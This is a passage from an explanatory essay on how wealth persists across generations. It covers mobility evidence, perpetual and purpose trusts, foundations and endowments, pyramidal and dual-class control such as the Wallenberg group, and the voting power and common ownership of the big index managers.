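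Home values are a poor guide to the wealth of someone who owns mostly shares. Housing made up only 20 to 25 per cent of American household wealth between 1913 and 1940, and an heir with a large portfolio and a modest house would count as having fallen out of the top 1 per cent. Kalsi and Ward checked this against a modern survey that records both housing and total wealth. About 70 per cent of its top 1 per cent left that group between 2011 and 2021, whether ranked by housing or by total wealth, but the survey includes few very rich people. Counting servants gave nearly the same result as home values. Of the households that had several servants, 71 per cent no longer had them ten years later. But servants went out of fashion over the period, and in 1930 only 15 per cent of households in the top 1 per cent had more than one.

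False matches are the other danger. If a rich man's grandson is confused with a stranger of the same name, the family seems to have lost its money. As a rough calculation, suppose half of all the matches were wrong and the strangers had the ordinary 1 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent. The true grandchildren would then need a chance of about 13 per cent to produce the observed 7 per cent. Even then, 87 per cent of them would have fallen out of the top 1 per cent, but the family advantage would be almost twice as large as it looks. When Kalsi and Ward kept only the more reliable matches from family trees, 92 per cent had fallen out.

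The ten-year and three-generation results are hard to reconcile unless the ten-year figure exaggerates how much families lose. If a family's chance of being in the top 1 per cent depended only on whether it had been there ten years earlier, and 72 per cent of top families left each decade, their descendants' chance of being there after 60 years would be about 1.04 per cent, almost the same as everyone else's. The actual figure, over at least 60 years, was 7 per cent. Many families must therefore have dropped just below the threshold and climbed back, or seemed to cross it only because of errors in a single census. In either case, they kept advantages that a single measurement of wealth does not capture.

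The censuses also give some reason to doubt that dividing a fortune among heirs does as much damage as the example assumes. Kalsi and Ward found that grandchildren from larger families were only slightly less likely to reach the top 1 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. They warn that this does not establish cause. Families may have offset the division by leaving more to one child or by marrying well, and more prosperous parents may have chosen to have more children.

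### Florence, 1427 and 2011

In 1427 Florence surveyed the wealth of about 10,000 households for tax purposes. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared that survey with the city's tax records for 2011. They had no family trees covering six centuries, so they compared surnames. They estimated how rich the people with each surname were in 1427, then tested whether people with the richer surnames were still better off in 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both sets of records, covering some 52,000 modern taxpayers.

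The link was weak but detectable. Surnames with twice as much wealth in 1427 had about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent more in 2011. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 had about 12 per cent more wealth than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. The difference for earnings was 5 per cent.

Sharing a surname does not prove descent. A family that moved to Florence in 1700 might happen to have the same name as a medieval banker, and the method would treat its members as his descendants. Such mistakes should mostly weaken the link. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames, or to names found mainly in Florence, the results held and if anything grew slightly stronger. They also reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the random versions produced a link as strong as the real one. The surnames therefore carry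 some information about wealth.

Missing families are harder to deal with. Fewer than half of the surnames of 1427 still appeared in the 2011 data, and nobody knows how the descendants of those who left the city fared. The data also exclude surnames with five or fewer taxpayers, for privacy reasons. Barone and Mocetti estimated wealth in 2011 from property income, so their figures leave out shares and other financial assets, which is a serious gap for a study of capital owners.

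Even a weak link is surprising after so long. For an advantage, measured proportionally, to survive about 20 generations at this strength, each generation would have to pass on a little over 80 per cent of it. If each had passed on only half, about a millionth would remain. Barone and Mocetti suggest that the link lasted partly because social mobility was very low in the fifteenth century, much lower than it is now. They also found that people were more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if their surname had been common in the same occupation in 1427. Some of the advantage may therefore have passed down through access to professions rather than through property.

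But 12 per cent is very little evidence of lasting economic power, because someone with 12 per cent more property than her neighbour has no noticeable influence over the economy. The Florentine records show that a family advantage can last for six centuries, but not that any fortune did.

### Families, odds and the owning class

Most descendants of rich families can fall out of the top 1 per cent and still be much more likely than other people to be in it. In a population of a million, the top 1 per cent has 10,000 members. Suppose 10,000 people have grandfathers who were in it, and 7 per cent of them are in it too. They take 700 of the places, which leaves 9,300 for the other 990,000 people, who each have a chance of about 0.9 per cent. More than nine in ten members then have no grandfather who was in the top 1 per cent, but people who do are still over seven times as likely as anyone else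 to be members.

This turnover need not reduce how much the top group owns. According to estimates that Kalsi and Ward cite, the richest 1 per cent of Americans held 48.7 per cent of the country's wealth in 1929, 39.0 per cent in 1940 and 34.9 per cent in 2022. The share fell, but the group still held more than a third after most of its families had changed. At the very top, wealth became more concentrated while the families changed. Arnott and colleagues calculate that the fortune needed to rank among the richest one in a million Americans rose from 13,800 times output per person in 1982 to 108,000 times in 2014.

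They think the turnover makes this concentration much less of a concern. That is reasonable if the worry is about hereditary families, since half of the Forbes 400's wealth is in new hands within a generation. But turnover is much less reassuring if the worry is that a small group holds a large share of everything, because new members can have the same influence and interests as those they replaced. Losses that shrink one family's fortune also don't necessarily reduce the wealth of the rich as a group. When one rich family pays another for an estate or a painting, the money leaves the first family's fortune but stays within the group.

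Some families have kept their fortunes for much longer than average. Korom and colleagues argue that most of them did so by keeping control of a family company. The Cargill family reportedly still owned about 88 per cent of the largest private company in America, and S. C. Johnson & Son had passed through five generations of one family. A few families kept their money together without the original business. The oil tycoon Sid Richardson left four great-nephews $2.8 million each, and their father pooled the $11.2 million in an investment firm. The brothers later built it into a fortune of about $5 billion.

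These cases come only from families who stayed rich, so they do not prove that holding a fortune together makes it last. Korom and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why inherited fortunes endure. They also suggest professional investment management and tax avoidance as reasons, but they had no solid evidence on whether rich families earn better returns.

Pooling stops the fortune from splitting into separate portfolios, so the heirs can vote and invest as one owner even as each has a smaller claim. In an ordinary family, pooling lasts only while the relatives agree, unless a trust or another legal arrangement binds them. After the Pritzker family's patriarch left its businesses, which included the Hyatt hotels, to eleven cousins, they decided to divide the holdings and did so.

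## Legal vehicles that let wealth outlast its owner

Someone who wants to stop her heirs from dividing a fortune can put it in a trust, foundation or similar legal vehicle, whose terms bind even relatives who never agreed to them. Each type of vehicle protects the fortune from a different source of loss.

### Family trusts

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries. The trustee legally owns the property and decides what to invest in and what to pay out, within limits the settlor chose. The beneficiaries have a right to benefit from the money but not to spend the capital.

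This reduces the drain from spending. Suppose the settlor lets the trustee pay out 2 per cent a year to heirs who would otherwise have spent 4 per cent. In the earlier example, that difference determined whether a family kept its whole share of total wealth after 90 years or only 17 per cent of it. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that periodic splurges have been an important limit on how long family fortunes last, and repeats Piketty's observation that such restrictions have become somewhat easier to set up. A trust can also protect its assets from a beneficiary's creditors, who generally have to wait until the trustee pays her.

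Each heir's payments still shrink as the family grows. Professional trustees also charge fees, and a fee of 0.5 per cent a year would take about 36 per cent of the fortune over 90 years.

### The rule against perpetuities

For centuries, English and American law also gave family trusts an end date. Under the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the seventeenth century onwards, a gift is valid only if the property's eventual owners are certain to be known no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift was made.

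Suppose a woman dies in 1930 and leaves shares in trust for her descendants, for as long as the rule permits. Her youngest grandchild, born in 1928, lives until 2012. The trust can continue until 2033, when the trustee must hand the capital to whoever is entitled to it. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that the period lets a person provide for the relatives she could have known and for the childhood of the next generation. Strictly, the rule limits how long ownership can remain uncertain, not how long a trust can last. But once the period is over and all the owners are known, they can end the trust together, and the settlor cannot prevent it.

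The rule was notoriously hard to apply because judges considered what could happen instead of what did. Suppose a man died in 1950 and left a fund to his married son for life, then to the son's widow for life, then to whichever of the son's descendants were still living. The son's wife might die, and he might marry a woman born in 1951, who might outlive everybody alive in 1950 by more than 21 years. The gift to the descendants was therefore void from the start, even if the son stayed with his first wife until he died. Many states later softened the rule by waiting to see what happened, and about half adopted some form of a 1986 model law that allows 90 years.

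According to Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, the rule was meant to keep property on the market and to limit control by the dead, who cannot foresee how circumstances will change. The first purpose matters less now that trustees can usually sell what they hold and reinvest the money. This ability also allows a trust to outlast the companies it owns.

### Perpetual trusts

A perpetual trust has no required end date. American demand for such trusts came largely from a change in tax law. Before 1986, a rich person could leave a fortune in trust to her daughter for life and then to her granddaughter for life, and neither death would trigger estate tax, because a life interest ends at death and leaves nothing to pass on. Congress closed this loophole with a tax on transfers that skip a generation. But it let each person put $1 million in trust free of the tax, an exemption that has since grown to $15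 million. Any growth in the trust is also exempt, and Congress set no limit on how long the exemption would last, leaving that to each state's law on perpetuities.

The tax greatly reduces what heirs keep. If $10 million grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation and spending, it reaches $143 million after 90 years untaxed. If the heirs own it outright and pay the current top rate of 40 per cent at three deaths, 30 years apart, they end up with $31 million. This has the same effect as losing 1.7 per cent of the wealth each year.

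But a trust that obeyed the old rule could also avoid all three of those taxes, since it could last about a century. Removing the end date helps only people born much later. In an example by Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, the first to benefit are the donor's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6 per cent of her genes.

South Dakota repealed the rule against perpetuities in 1983, three years before the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax. According to Kraning's *Trust the Process*, the legislators were probably thinking of the Homestake Mining Company, whose gold mine had opened in 1876, and not of trusts. At first the repeal had almost no effect on the state's trust industry. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's *Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006) found that, in general, states that repealed the rule before the 1986 tax did not gain trust business until the tax existed. This is fairly good evidence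 that few rich Americans cared enough about controlling their property forever to move it to another state. Most who later set up perpetual trusts seem to have done so to save tax.

Once the exemption existed, states competed for trust business. Only three had repealed the rule before 1986, but nearly half had repealed it, fully or in effect, by the time of Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (2008). Others kept a limit but made it extremely long, such as the 1,000 years Florida now allows.

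To estimate how much money moved, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used yearly reports that banks and other institutional trustees filed with federal regulators. They compared the change in trust assets in states that repealed the rule with the change in states that kept it, adjusting for other legal and economic differences. Up to 2003, repeal raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 per cent. Seventeen states had repealed the rule by then, which implies a total of roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all trust assets in the reports. This total is an estimate with a margin of error, and it leaves out trusts run by relatives or family lawyers. Only states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts gained any business, which again suggests that donors cared about tax.

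Newer figures are much larger but measure something else. South Dakota's trust companies held $814 billion at the end of 2024, nearly five times the total ten years earlier, according to *A Handful of States Have Become Havens for Carried Interest* (2025), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Kraning puts the total at $104 billion in 2011 and $607 billion in 2021. The state had 114 trust companies in 2026, according to the South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026).

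Much of this money has little to do with dynasties. Strubinger (2024) reports in *Crypto recovery drives $76 billion increase for trust assets in South Dakota* that the director of the banking division attributes the swings in the total largely to cryptocurrency. Foreigners also use the state's trusts for secrecy, and Americans use them to avoid income tax. One private equity executive in California put the profits from future deals in a South Dakota trust and saved more than $10 million in state tax on $100 million. But Kraning thinks the total is too low because it omits trusts run by most of the large banks. Nobody seems to know how much money is in trusts that will last for centuries.

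### Owners that never die

A charitable foundation or an endowment (a pool of capital that supports a university or another charity) has no heirs, unlike a family trust, so it never splits and never pays estate tax.

A medieval English lord profited when a landowner under him died. The heir paid to take over the land, the lord usually kept the income if the heir was a child, and the land came back to him if there was no heir. Lords recognised that they would lose these benefits for good if the land went to a monastery, which never died. Lawyers called ownership by such a body mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned transfers of land to religious houses and let the lord take any land transferred illegally.

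The payments worked like an estate tax, and monasteries escaped them for the same reason that a perpetual trust escapes estate tax. Kings sold exemptions from the ban, and landowners got around it by giving land to friends who held it for a monastery's benefit, an arrangement that later developed into the trust. Parliament extended the ban to those arrangements in 1391.

### The 5 per cent rule

A private foundation in the United States, usually funded by one person, family or company, can last for ever, but it must pay out about 5 per cent of the value of its investments each year. Grants and reasonable running costs both count towards this. The foundation also pays a tax of 1.39 per cent on its investment income.

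Whether a foundation still grows depends on how growth is measured. The table assumes that the foundation pays out exactly 5 per cent, the tax applies to its whole return, prices rise 2.5 per cent a year, and total wealth grows 3 per cent a year faster than prices.

| What the foundation keeps constant | Yearly return it needs, before inflation |
|---|---|
| Its value in dollars | 5.1% |
| Its purchasing power | 7.6% |
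| Its share of total wealth | 10.6% |

Over the past century the whole US stock market returned 10.1 per cent a year, with inflation at about 3 per cent. A foundation that earned this and paid out 5 per cent a year would have grown by about 2 per cent a year after inflation, or nearly sixfold in 90 years. If total wealth grew by 3 per cent a year after inflation, the foundation's share of it would have fallen to about 40 per cent of its initial level. The payout rule therefore lets a well-invested foundation grow richer indefinitely, but normally prevents its share of total wealth from continually rising.

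Trammell says that foundations can largely avoid the payout rule in various ways. One is to give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The gift counts as a payout, but federal law sets no deadline for the fund to pass the money on.

### University endowments

Universities do not have to follow the payout rule, though most choose to spend between 4 and 5 per cent. Piketty's evidence on their returns, which Trammell uses, covers 1980 to 2010, when American endowments did extremely well. They earned an average of 8.2 per cent a year after inflation and management costs. Endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 per cent, while Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent. Piketty argues that large funds earn more because they can hire better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. An endowment that earned 10.2 per cent and spent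 5 per cent would have grown more than fourfold in 30 years without any new gifts.

Those were unusually good years for investors, and the more recent record is weaker. In the ten years to June 2024, the average endowment earned 6.8 per cent a year before inflation, according to the annual survey by NACUBO, the association of university business officers. Inflation took about 2.8 points of that, and average spending in the last of those years was 4.8 per cent. At those rates, an endowment would shrink by nearly 1 per cent a year in real terms without new gifts. University donors keep giving, but a family trust cannot count on new gifts. An endowment's growth over a century therefore partly reflects the university's fundraising, which makes it a less reliable measure of how well capital grows by itself.

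In 2017 Congress also introduced a 1.4 per cent tax on the investment income of the richest private universities. A 2025 law replaced this single rate with rates that rise with the size of a university's endowment per student, for tax years starting in 2026 or later.

| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
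| Above $2 million | 8% |

The law exempts public universities and, since the 2025 change, private ones with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students. For an endowment that earns 8 per cent a year, all of it taxable, the top rate costs about 0.6 per cent of the endowment each year. After 30 years, the endowment would be about 14 per cent smaller than under the old rate. The tax still takes much less from the endowment than the university's own spending does.

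### Purpose trusts

A foundation has to serve the public, and someone, usually a state's attorney general, can take it to court if it doesn't. A purpose trust need not benefit any human being. English courts traditionally refused to enforce private trusts of this kind, because there was no beneficiary to complain if the trustee ignored the terms. They made a few exceptions, such as for the care of pets and graves.

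Several offshore jurisdictions and many US states now allow purpose trusts more widely, though they often require the settlor to name someone to enforce them. South Dakota added "special purpose trusts" in 2006. Kraning's examples are again an animal and a gravesite, but offshore lawyers also use purpose trusts to hold all the shares of a company that is meant to have no ordinary owner. Foundations can hold companies too, which raises questions about control more than about wealth.

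A purpose trust has no human beneficiary, so nobody has a right to its income, there is no family to grow faster than the fortune, and no death triggers estate tax. Unlike a charity, it is usually not exempt from income tax. Some states limit how long it can last, and a widely used model law suggests 21 years. Because a beneficiary has the most reason to sue a dishonest or careless trustee, not having one would be a serious problem if an AI system did the trustee's work.

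### What still ends them

None of these vehicles is as permanent as its documents claim. A state can seize the assets, however well the trustees have invested them. England had had mortmain laws, meant to slow the growth of religious estates, for more than 250 years when Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. The Crown then sold much of it.

Inflation can slowly erode a fund that is meant to last. In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel told his executors to put his fortune in safe securities, which for half a century meant mostly bonds and loans. Inflation and taxes cut the prize's purchasing power to well under half of its 1901 level. In 1953 the Swedish government let the Nobel Foundation invest in shares, but the prize did not regain its 1901 purchasing power until 1991.

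Benjamin Franklin's instructions, unlike Nobel's, became hard to follow. Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5 per cent interest to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach about £4 million (roughly $18 million at the exchange rate of his day) after 200 years, even if the city spent £100,000 halfway through. But apprenticeship declined, suitable borrowers became scarce, and some did not repay. After 200 years, Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. Money compounds only if someone keeps finding good uses for it, and Franklin's terms made that difficult.

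Courts can change a donor's instructions that have become impossible, illegal or wasteful. In 1831 the banker Stephen Girard left money to found a Philadelphia school for poor white orphan boys, and in 1968 a federal court required it to admit Black pupils. The school is still open, so Girard's wealth has outlasted one of the conditions he set for its use.

South Dakota has also made private trusts easier to change. It relaxed its rules on modifying trusts in 1998, and since 2007 it has allowed "decanting", in which a trustee moves the property into a new trust with different terms. It revised the decanting rules again in March 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *South Dakota Revises Trust Provisions, Authorizes Grantor Income Tax Reimbursement*, 2026). This flexibility makes a trust less likely to be stuck with useless instructions, but it gives trustees more freedom to depart from what the settlor wanted.

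Trustees can also put a trust at risk. In the 1990s, the five trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that funds schools for Native Hawaiian children, paid themselves close to $1 million a year each. All five had left by the end of 1999, after the Internal Revenue Service threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption. The trust survived only because outsiders had the power to step in.

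### Protection from the politics of the day

The permanence that worried medieval lords can reasonably be defended as a source of independence. A university or charity with its own capital doesn't have to please the government or donors to get each year's funding, so it can support unpopular research, defend people whom the majority dislikes, or wait for a hostile government to leave office.

In April 2025, Harvard, which then had an endowment of about $53 billion, rejected the Trump administration's demands for changes to its governance, hiring and admissions. The administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants. Harvard sued, put $250 million of its own money into research in May, and won a ruling in September that the freeze was unlawful. A poorer university would have found it much harder to hold out for those five months. But Columbia, with an endowment of about $15 billion,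 settled a similar dispute that July for more than $200 million, so even a very large endowment does not guarantee independence.

Donors' instructions also restrict about 80 per cent of Harvard's endowment, so the university cannot freely spend it on whatever is under attack. Harvard gains some of its independence from current politicians by accepting limits set by donors who have since died. Permanence also protects bad purposes, since the law gives a segregated school the same protection as a civil rights charity until a court intervenes.

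Unpopular work does not always need a permanent owner, either. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated American South. He opposed perpetual endowments and required his foundation to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died.

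## How ownership turns into control

A broad portfolio can survive the death of its companies, but it gives its owner very few votes in each of them. If Harvard had put its $53 billion endowment into a fund of every listed US company, it would have owned less than 0.1 per cent of each, too little to influence any board. The same money would have bought just over half of a single company worth $100 billion. Several devices let an owner get more votes than her money would normally buy.

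### Pyramids and extra votes

In a pyramid, an owner controls one company, which controls a second, which controls a third. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of a company called Alpha, and members of the public own the other shares at every level:

Family → 51% of Alpha → 51% of Beta → 51% of Gamma

The family chooses Alpha's directors, who vote Alpha's shares in Beta and so choose Beta's directors. Beta's directors vote its shares in Gamma, so the family in effect picks Gamma's board. But the family has a claim on only about 13 per cent of Gamma's profits (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). The table assumes that Gamma is worth $1 billion and that Alpha and Beta own nothing else.

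| How the family controls Gamma | Family's share of Gamma's profits | Family money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 51% | $510 million |
| Through Beta | 26% | $260 million |
| Through Alpha and Beta | 13% | $133 million |

With the $510 million that direct control would cost, the family could control three such pyramids and have more than $100 million left over. It would hold a majority of the votes in every firm, and its stakes would be spread widely enough to protect it when a firm dies.

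Dual-class shares have the same effect within one company. If a tenth of the shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, the owner of that tenth has 52.6 per cent of the votes. A family that used such shares at all three levels of the pyramid would control Gamma with a claim on 0.1 per cent of its profits.

*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) analyses both devices along with cross-ownership, in which the companies in a group hold each other's shares. It argues that the cost to other shareholders can be ten times larger than under an owner who has most of the cash-flow rights. Suppose Gamma overpays by $10 million for supplies from a firm that its controlling family owns outright. The family bears $5.1 million of that loss if it owns 51 per cent of Gamma directly, but only $1.3 million if it controls Gamma through the pyramid.

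Pyramids are common in much of the world, and the Japanese zaibatsu were family pyramids. Morck (2003) describes pyramids as unknown in the United States and Britain, where economists have often overlooked them for that reason. American families mostly use other methods. Villalonga and Amit found that the gap between votes and cash flow in US family firms comes mainly from dual-class shares and voting agreements, and rarely from trusts and foundations, although these often hold shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has less than 15 per cent of Meta's shares and about 61 per cent of its votes.

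Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, reason that if political influence depends on what a family controls rather than what it owns, a pyramid of firms greatly multiplies the family's influence. The family can then press for laws on property and capital markets that protect its position.

### The Wallenberg group

André Oscar Wallenberg founded Stockholms Enskilda Bank in 1856. During the long slump that began in the 1870s, several of the bank's industrial borrowers could not repay their loans. According to Wallenberg Foundations' *First Generation*, the bank had to choose between bankrupting these companies and helping to run them, and in several cases it became a major shareholder. A Swedish law later made it hard for banks to keep such shares, so in 1916 the bank moved them into a new holding company, Investor AB.

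Investor AB's *Annual report 2015* (2016) lists twelve of the companies Investor owned shares in at the end of 1917, and estimates that Investor has had a stake in more than 250 companies since it was founded. Only one of the twelve is still among its 13 main listed holdings.

| What happened | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stayed | Atlas Diesel, now the compressor maker Atlas Copco |
| Left Investor, but other Wallenberg companies still hold large stakes | SKF, the largest holding in 1917; Stora Kopparberg, now part of Stora Enso |
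| Left the group | The railways, the Göta canal company, the truck maker Scania |
| Entered later | Astra (1924, for one krona), Asea (1925), Ericsson (1950), Electrolux (1956), Wärtsilä (2012) |

Some of the later arrivals have also merged or split up. Astra became part of AstraZeneca, Asea became part of ABB, and Electrolux spun off Husqvarna. Investor still owns shares in all the successors.

Control works through two layers of unequal votes. Each of Investor's A shares carries one vote and each B share a tenth of a vote. A shares make up about 41 per cent of the capital but 87 per cent of the votes, so the smallest stake that carries half of the votes is 23.3 per cent of the capital, all in A shares. The Wallenberg Foundations report exactly this stake, and 50 per cent of the votes, for their three largest foundations. Investor often has a larger share of the votes than of the capital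 in the companies below it. The table combines its stakes, from Investor AB's *Annual report 2025*, with the foundations' 23.3 per cent of Investor.

| Company | Investor's share of capital | Investor's share of votes | Foundations' share of profits through Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab | 30.2% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| SEB (bank) | 21.8% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Electrolux | 17.9% | 30.4% | 4.2% |
| Atlas Copco | 17.1% | 22.3% | 4.0% |
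| ABB | 14.4% | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Ericsson | 9.9% | 24.8% | 2.3% |

None of these stakes is a majority, so Investor can influence these companies but cannot simply command them. Its influence comes from being the largest or one of the largest owners, and from its people, who sit on 12 of the 13 boards and chair four of them. Companies can also limit the votes of large owners. Investor owns 10.2 per cent of Nasdaq, the exchange operator, but Nasdaq lets no single owner vote more than 5 per cent of the shares.

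According to Westpac's *Sweden's leading business dynasty prepares for succession*, the Wallenbergs control 35 per cent of the value of the Swedish stock exchange. That figure presumably includes the full value of companies in which Investor has only a minority stake, so it measures their influence rather than their wealth.

The family has an even smaller personal claim on the money. Its members chair the foundations and the main holding companies, but the dividends from the foundations' shares must go to the foundations' purposes, chiefly Swedish research. The largest foundation, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, started in 1917 with shares worth SEK 744 million in today's money and now has SEK 303 billion. That is growth of about 5.7 per cent a year after inflation, including any later gifts. In 2025 it awarded about SEK 2.5 billion in grants, or 0.8 per cent of its assets. American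 law would require it to pay out roughly 5 per cent, and would generally limit the foundation and its insiders to 20 per cent of a company's votes.

The group has nearly lost control more than once. In 1971 the family's bank merged with a larger rival, and the family's power over the combined bank declined. In 1982 the car maker Volvo, which the family had invited to take a quarter of Atlas Copco, unexpectedly bought a large stake in Stora Kopparberg too. Investor's managers bought back both stakes, partly with SEK 3 billion raised from shareholders, then the largest sum any Swedish company had raised. The group needed access to a great deal of cash, as well as unequal voting rights, to keep control.

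The Wallenberg family is also one survivor among many families that tried to do the same, and most of this history comes from its own publications. Ivar Kreuger, another Swede, built a larger international business empire in the 1920s, selling investors shares that carried a thousandth of a vote each. It collapsed after his death in 1932, and the Wallenbergs later became major owners of Ericsson, one of its former companies.

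### The three index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street get their votes from shares that their index and other funds hold for savers. Ericsson's *Shareholders* shows that, at the end of 2025, the three together held almost 9 per cent of the company's capital but only 5.4 per cent of the votes. Investor AB held only slightly more capital but had nearly five times as many votes.

In the United States, where most companies give each share one vote, the three managers are much stronger. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that they together hold 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500 and are the top shareholders in more than three quarters of its companies. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) gives about 20 per cent for the whole US stock market. Their share of the votes cast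 is higher, because many small shareholders never vote. If the three hold 20 per cent of a company and owners of only 80 per cent of the shares vote, the three cast 25 per cent of the votes. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that 25 per cent was their average share of the votes at S&P 500 companies and projected that it could reach 40 per cent.

A quarter of the votes can decide a close contest. If all three managers cast their combined quarter for one side, that side needs only a third of the remaining votes to win, while its opponents need two thirds. If the managers held 40 per cent, the side they supported would need only a sixth of the rest.

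John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in a 2018 paper and a 2023 book that about a dozen people at index managers and similar institutions would soon have practical power over most large US companies. He called this the "problem of twelve". These people need not plan it or own much themselves, because the power comes from savers choosing cheap funds and the fund business favouring a few very large firms. Coates considers index funds valuable for savers, which makes it hard to solve the problem by breaking the funds up.

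Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) agree that the three managers have great power but argue that they have little reason to use it well. Suppose an index manager holds $20 billion of a company's shares for its clients and charges them 0.05 per cent a year. If it helps to raise the company's value by 1 per cent, the clients gain $200 million and the manager's yearly fee rises by $100,000. An activist hedge fund with a $1 billion stake and a fee of 20 per cent of profits would earn $2 million from the same increase. Rival funds that track the same index gain as much as the manager's own funds, so its work doesn't help it attract customers. The manager may also want the company's pension business, and it risks a political backlash if it uses its votes too boldly.

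Other law professors are less pessimistic. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019) that index funds have to compete with funds that pick shares, and can do so partly by improving companies whose shares they cannot sell.

Recent votes fit the picture of deference. In 2025 Vanguard supported 8.6 per cent of dissident shareholders' board nominees, State Street 11 per cent and BlackRock 14 per cent, according to Goswami. Company management's proposals received 95.6 per cent support on average, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), and the ten largest US fund managers supported them more than the next forty did. These votes show little sign that the fund managers have a programme of their own, though low support for dissidents does not prove that the managers are lazy,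 since some dissidents are wrong.

### An owner of all the competitors

Even without a programme, a shareholder who owns part of every company in an industry may have different interests from one who owns part of only one. Suppose an airline could raise its profit by $10 million by cutting fares, mostly by attracting other airlines' passengers. Its rivals' profits would fall by $16 million, and the airlines' business customers would save $8 million.

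| Investor owns 10% of | Effect of the fare cut on the investor |
|---|---|
| The first airline only | Gains $1.0 million |
| Every airline | Loses $0.6 million |
| Every airline and all the business customers | Gains $0.2 million |

An investor who owns shares in every airline would prefer that none of them cut fares. But an investor in the whole economy also owns companies that buy tickets, and may buy them herself, so she could gain or lose from lower fares. Economists call the overlap between competitors' shareholders common ownership. It can change prices only if airline managers take it into account.

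José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They combined US ticket prices from 2001 to 2014 with records of who owned each airline, and followed fares on the same routes over time. To measure concentration on a route, they started with the usual index, which squares each airline's percentage market share and adds up the results. Two airlines with half of the passengers each score 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. They then added points for common ownership, based on how much weight one airline's shareholders would want it to give to another's profits. For airlines A and B, the weight that A gives to B is

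sum of (each investor's votes in A × stake in B) ÷ sum of (each investor's votes in A × stake in A)

Suppose one fund owns 20 per cent of both airlines. The answer depends enormously on who owns the other 80 per cent.

| Owners of the other 80% | Weight on the rival's profit | Points added to the route's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A different founder in each airline | 0.06 | About 290 |
| Thousands of small shareholders | Almost 1 | Almost 5,000 |

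The fund has little effect on the formula's result when a founder is in charge, but when shareholders are scattered, the formula treats the fund as if it ran both airlines and counts the route as a monopoly. The formula has no term for the fund manager's attention or effort.

On average, common ownership added more than 2,000 points to a route's concentration score, over ten times the increase that US antitrust authorities then presumed would harm competition in a concentrated market. Azar and colleagues estimated that it raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent. They also tested this with BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager, which changed the overlap in airlines' ownership for reasons unrelated to any one route. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased the overlap most.

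Several later studies dispute this result. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) separated the parts of the measure and found that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned them. Growing demand on a route, for example, can change both market shares and fares without any action by shareholders. The original result also depended on how much control shareholders were assumed to keep while an airline was bankrupt, and several large airlines went through bankruptcy in those years. Pauline Kennedy and colleagues (2017) modelled the airlines' pricing decisions more directly and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry (2021) argued that effects previously attributed to mergers of fund managers, including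 the one in 2009, probably reflected the financial crisis.

Evidence from another industry also points against an effect. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) studied American breakfast cereals, whose makers have many shareholders in common. They found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies considering the interests of their rivals' shareholders. By contrast, Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) found that top managers' pay depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is higher. Investors could therefore soften competition without giving any orders, since executives with weaker incentives may not compete as hard.

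The motive to soften competition follows arithmetically from owning shares in rival firms, but the evidence that airlines acted on it looks weak after later studies. A common owner who does nothing about prices may still benefit from softer competition if managers are timid or rivals avoid price wars for their own reasons. It is hard to distinguish these explanations from shareholder influence using prices alone.

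### Courts, regulators and client voting

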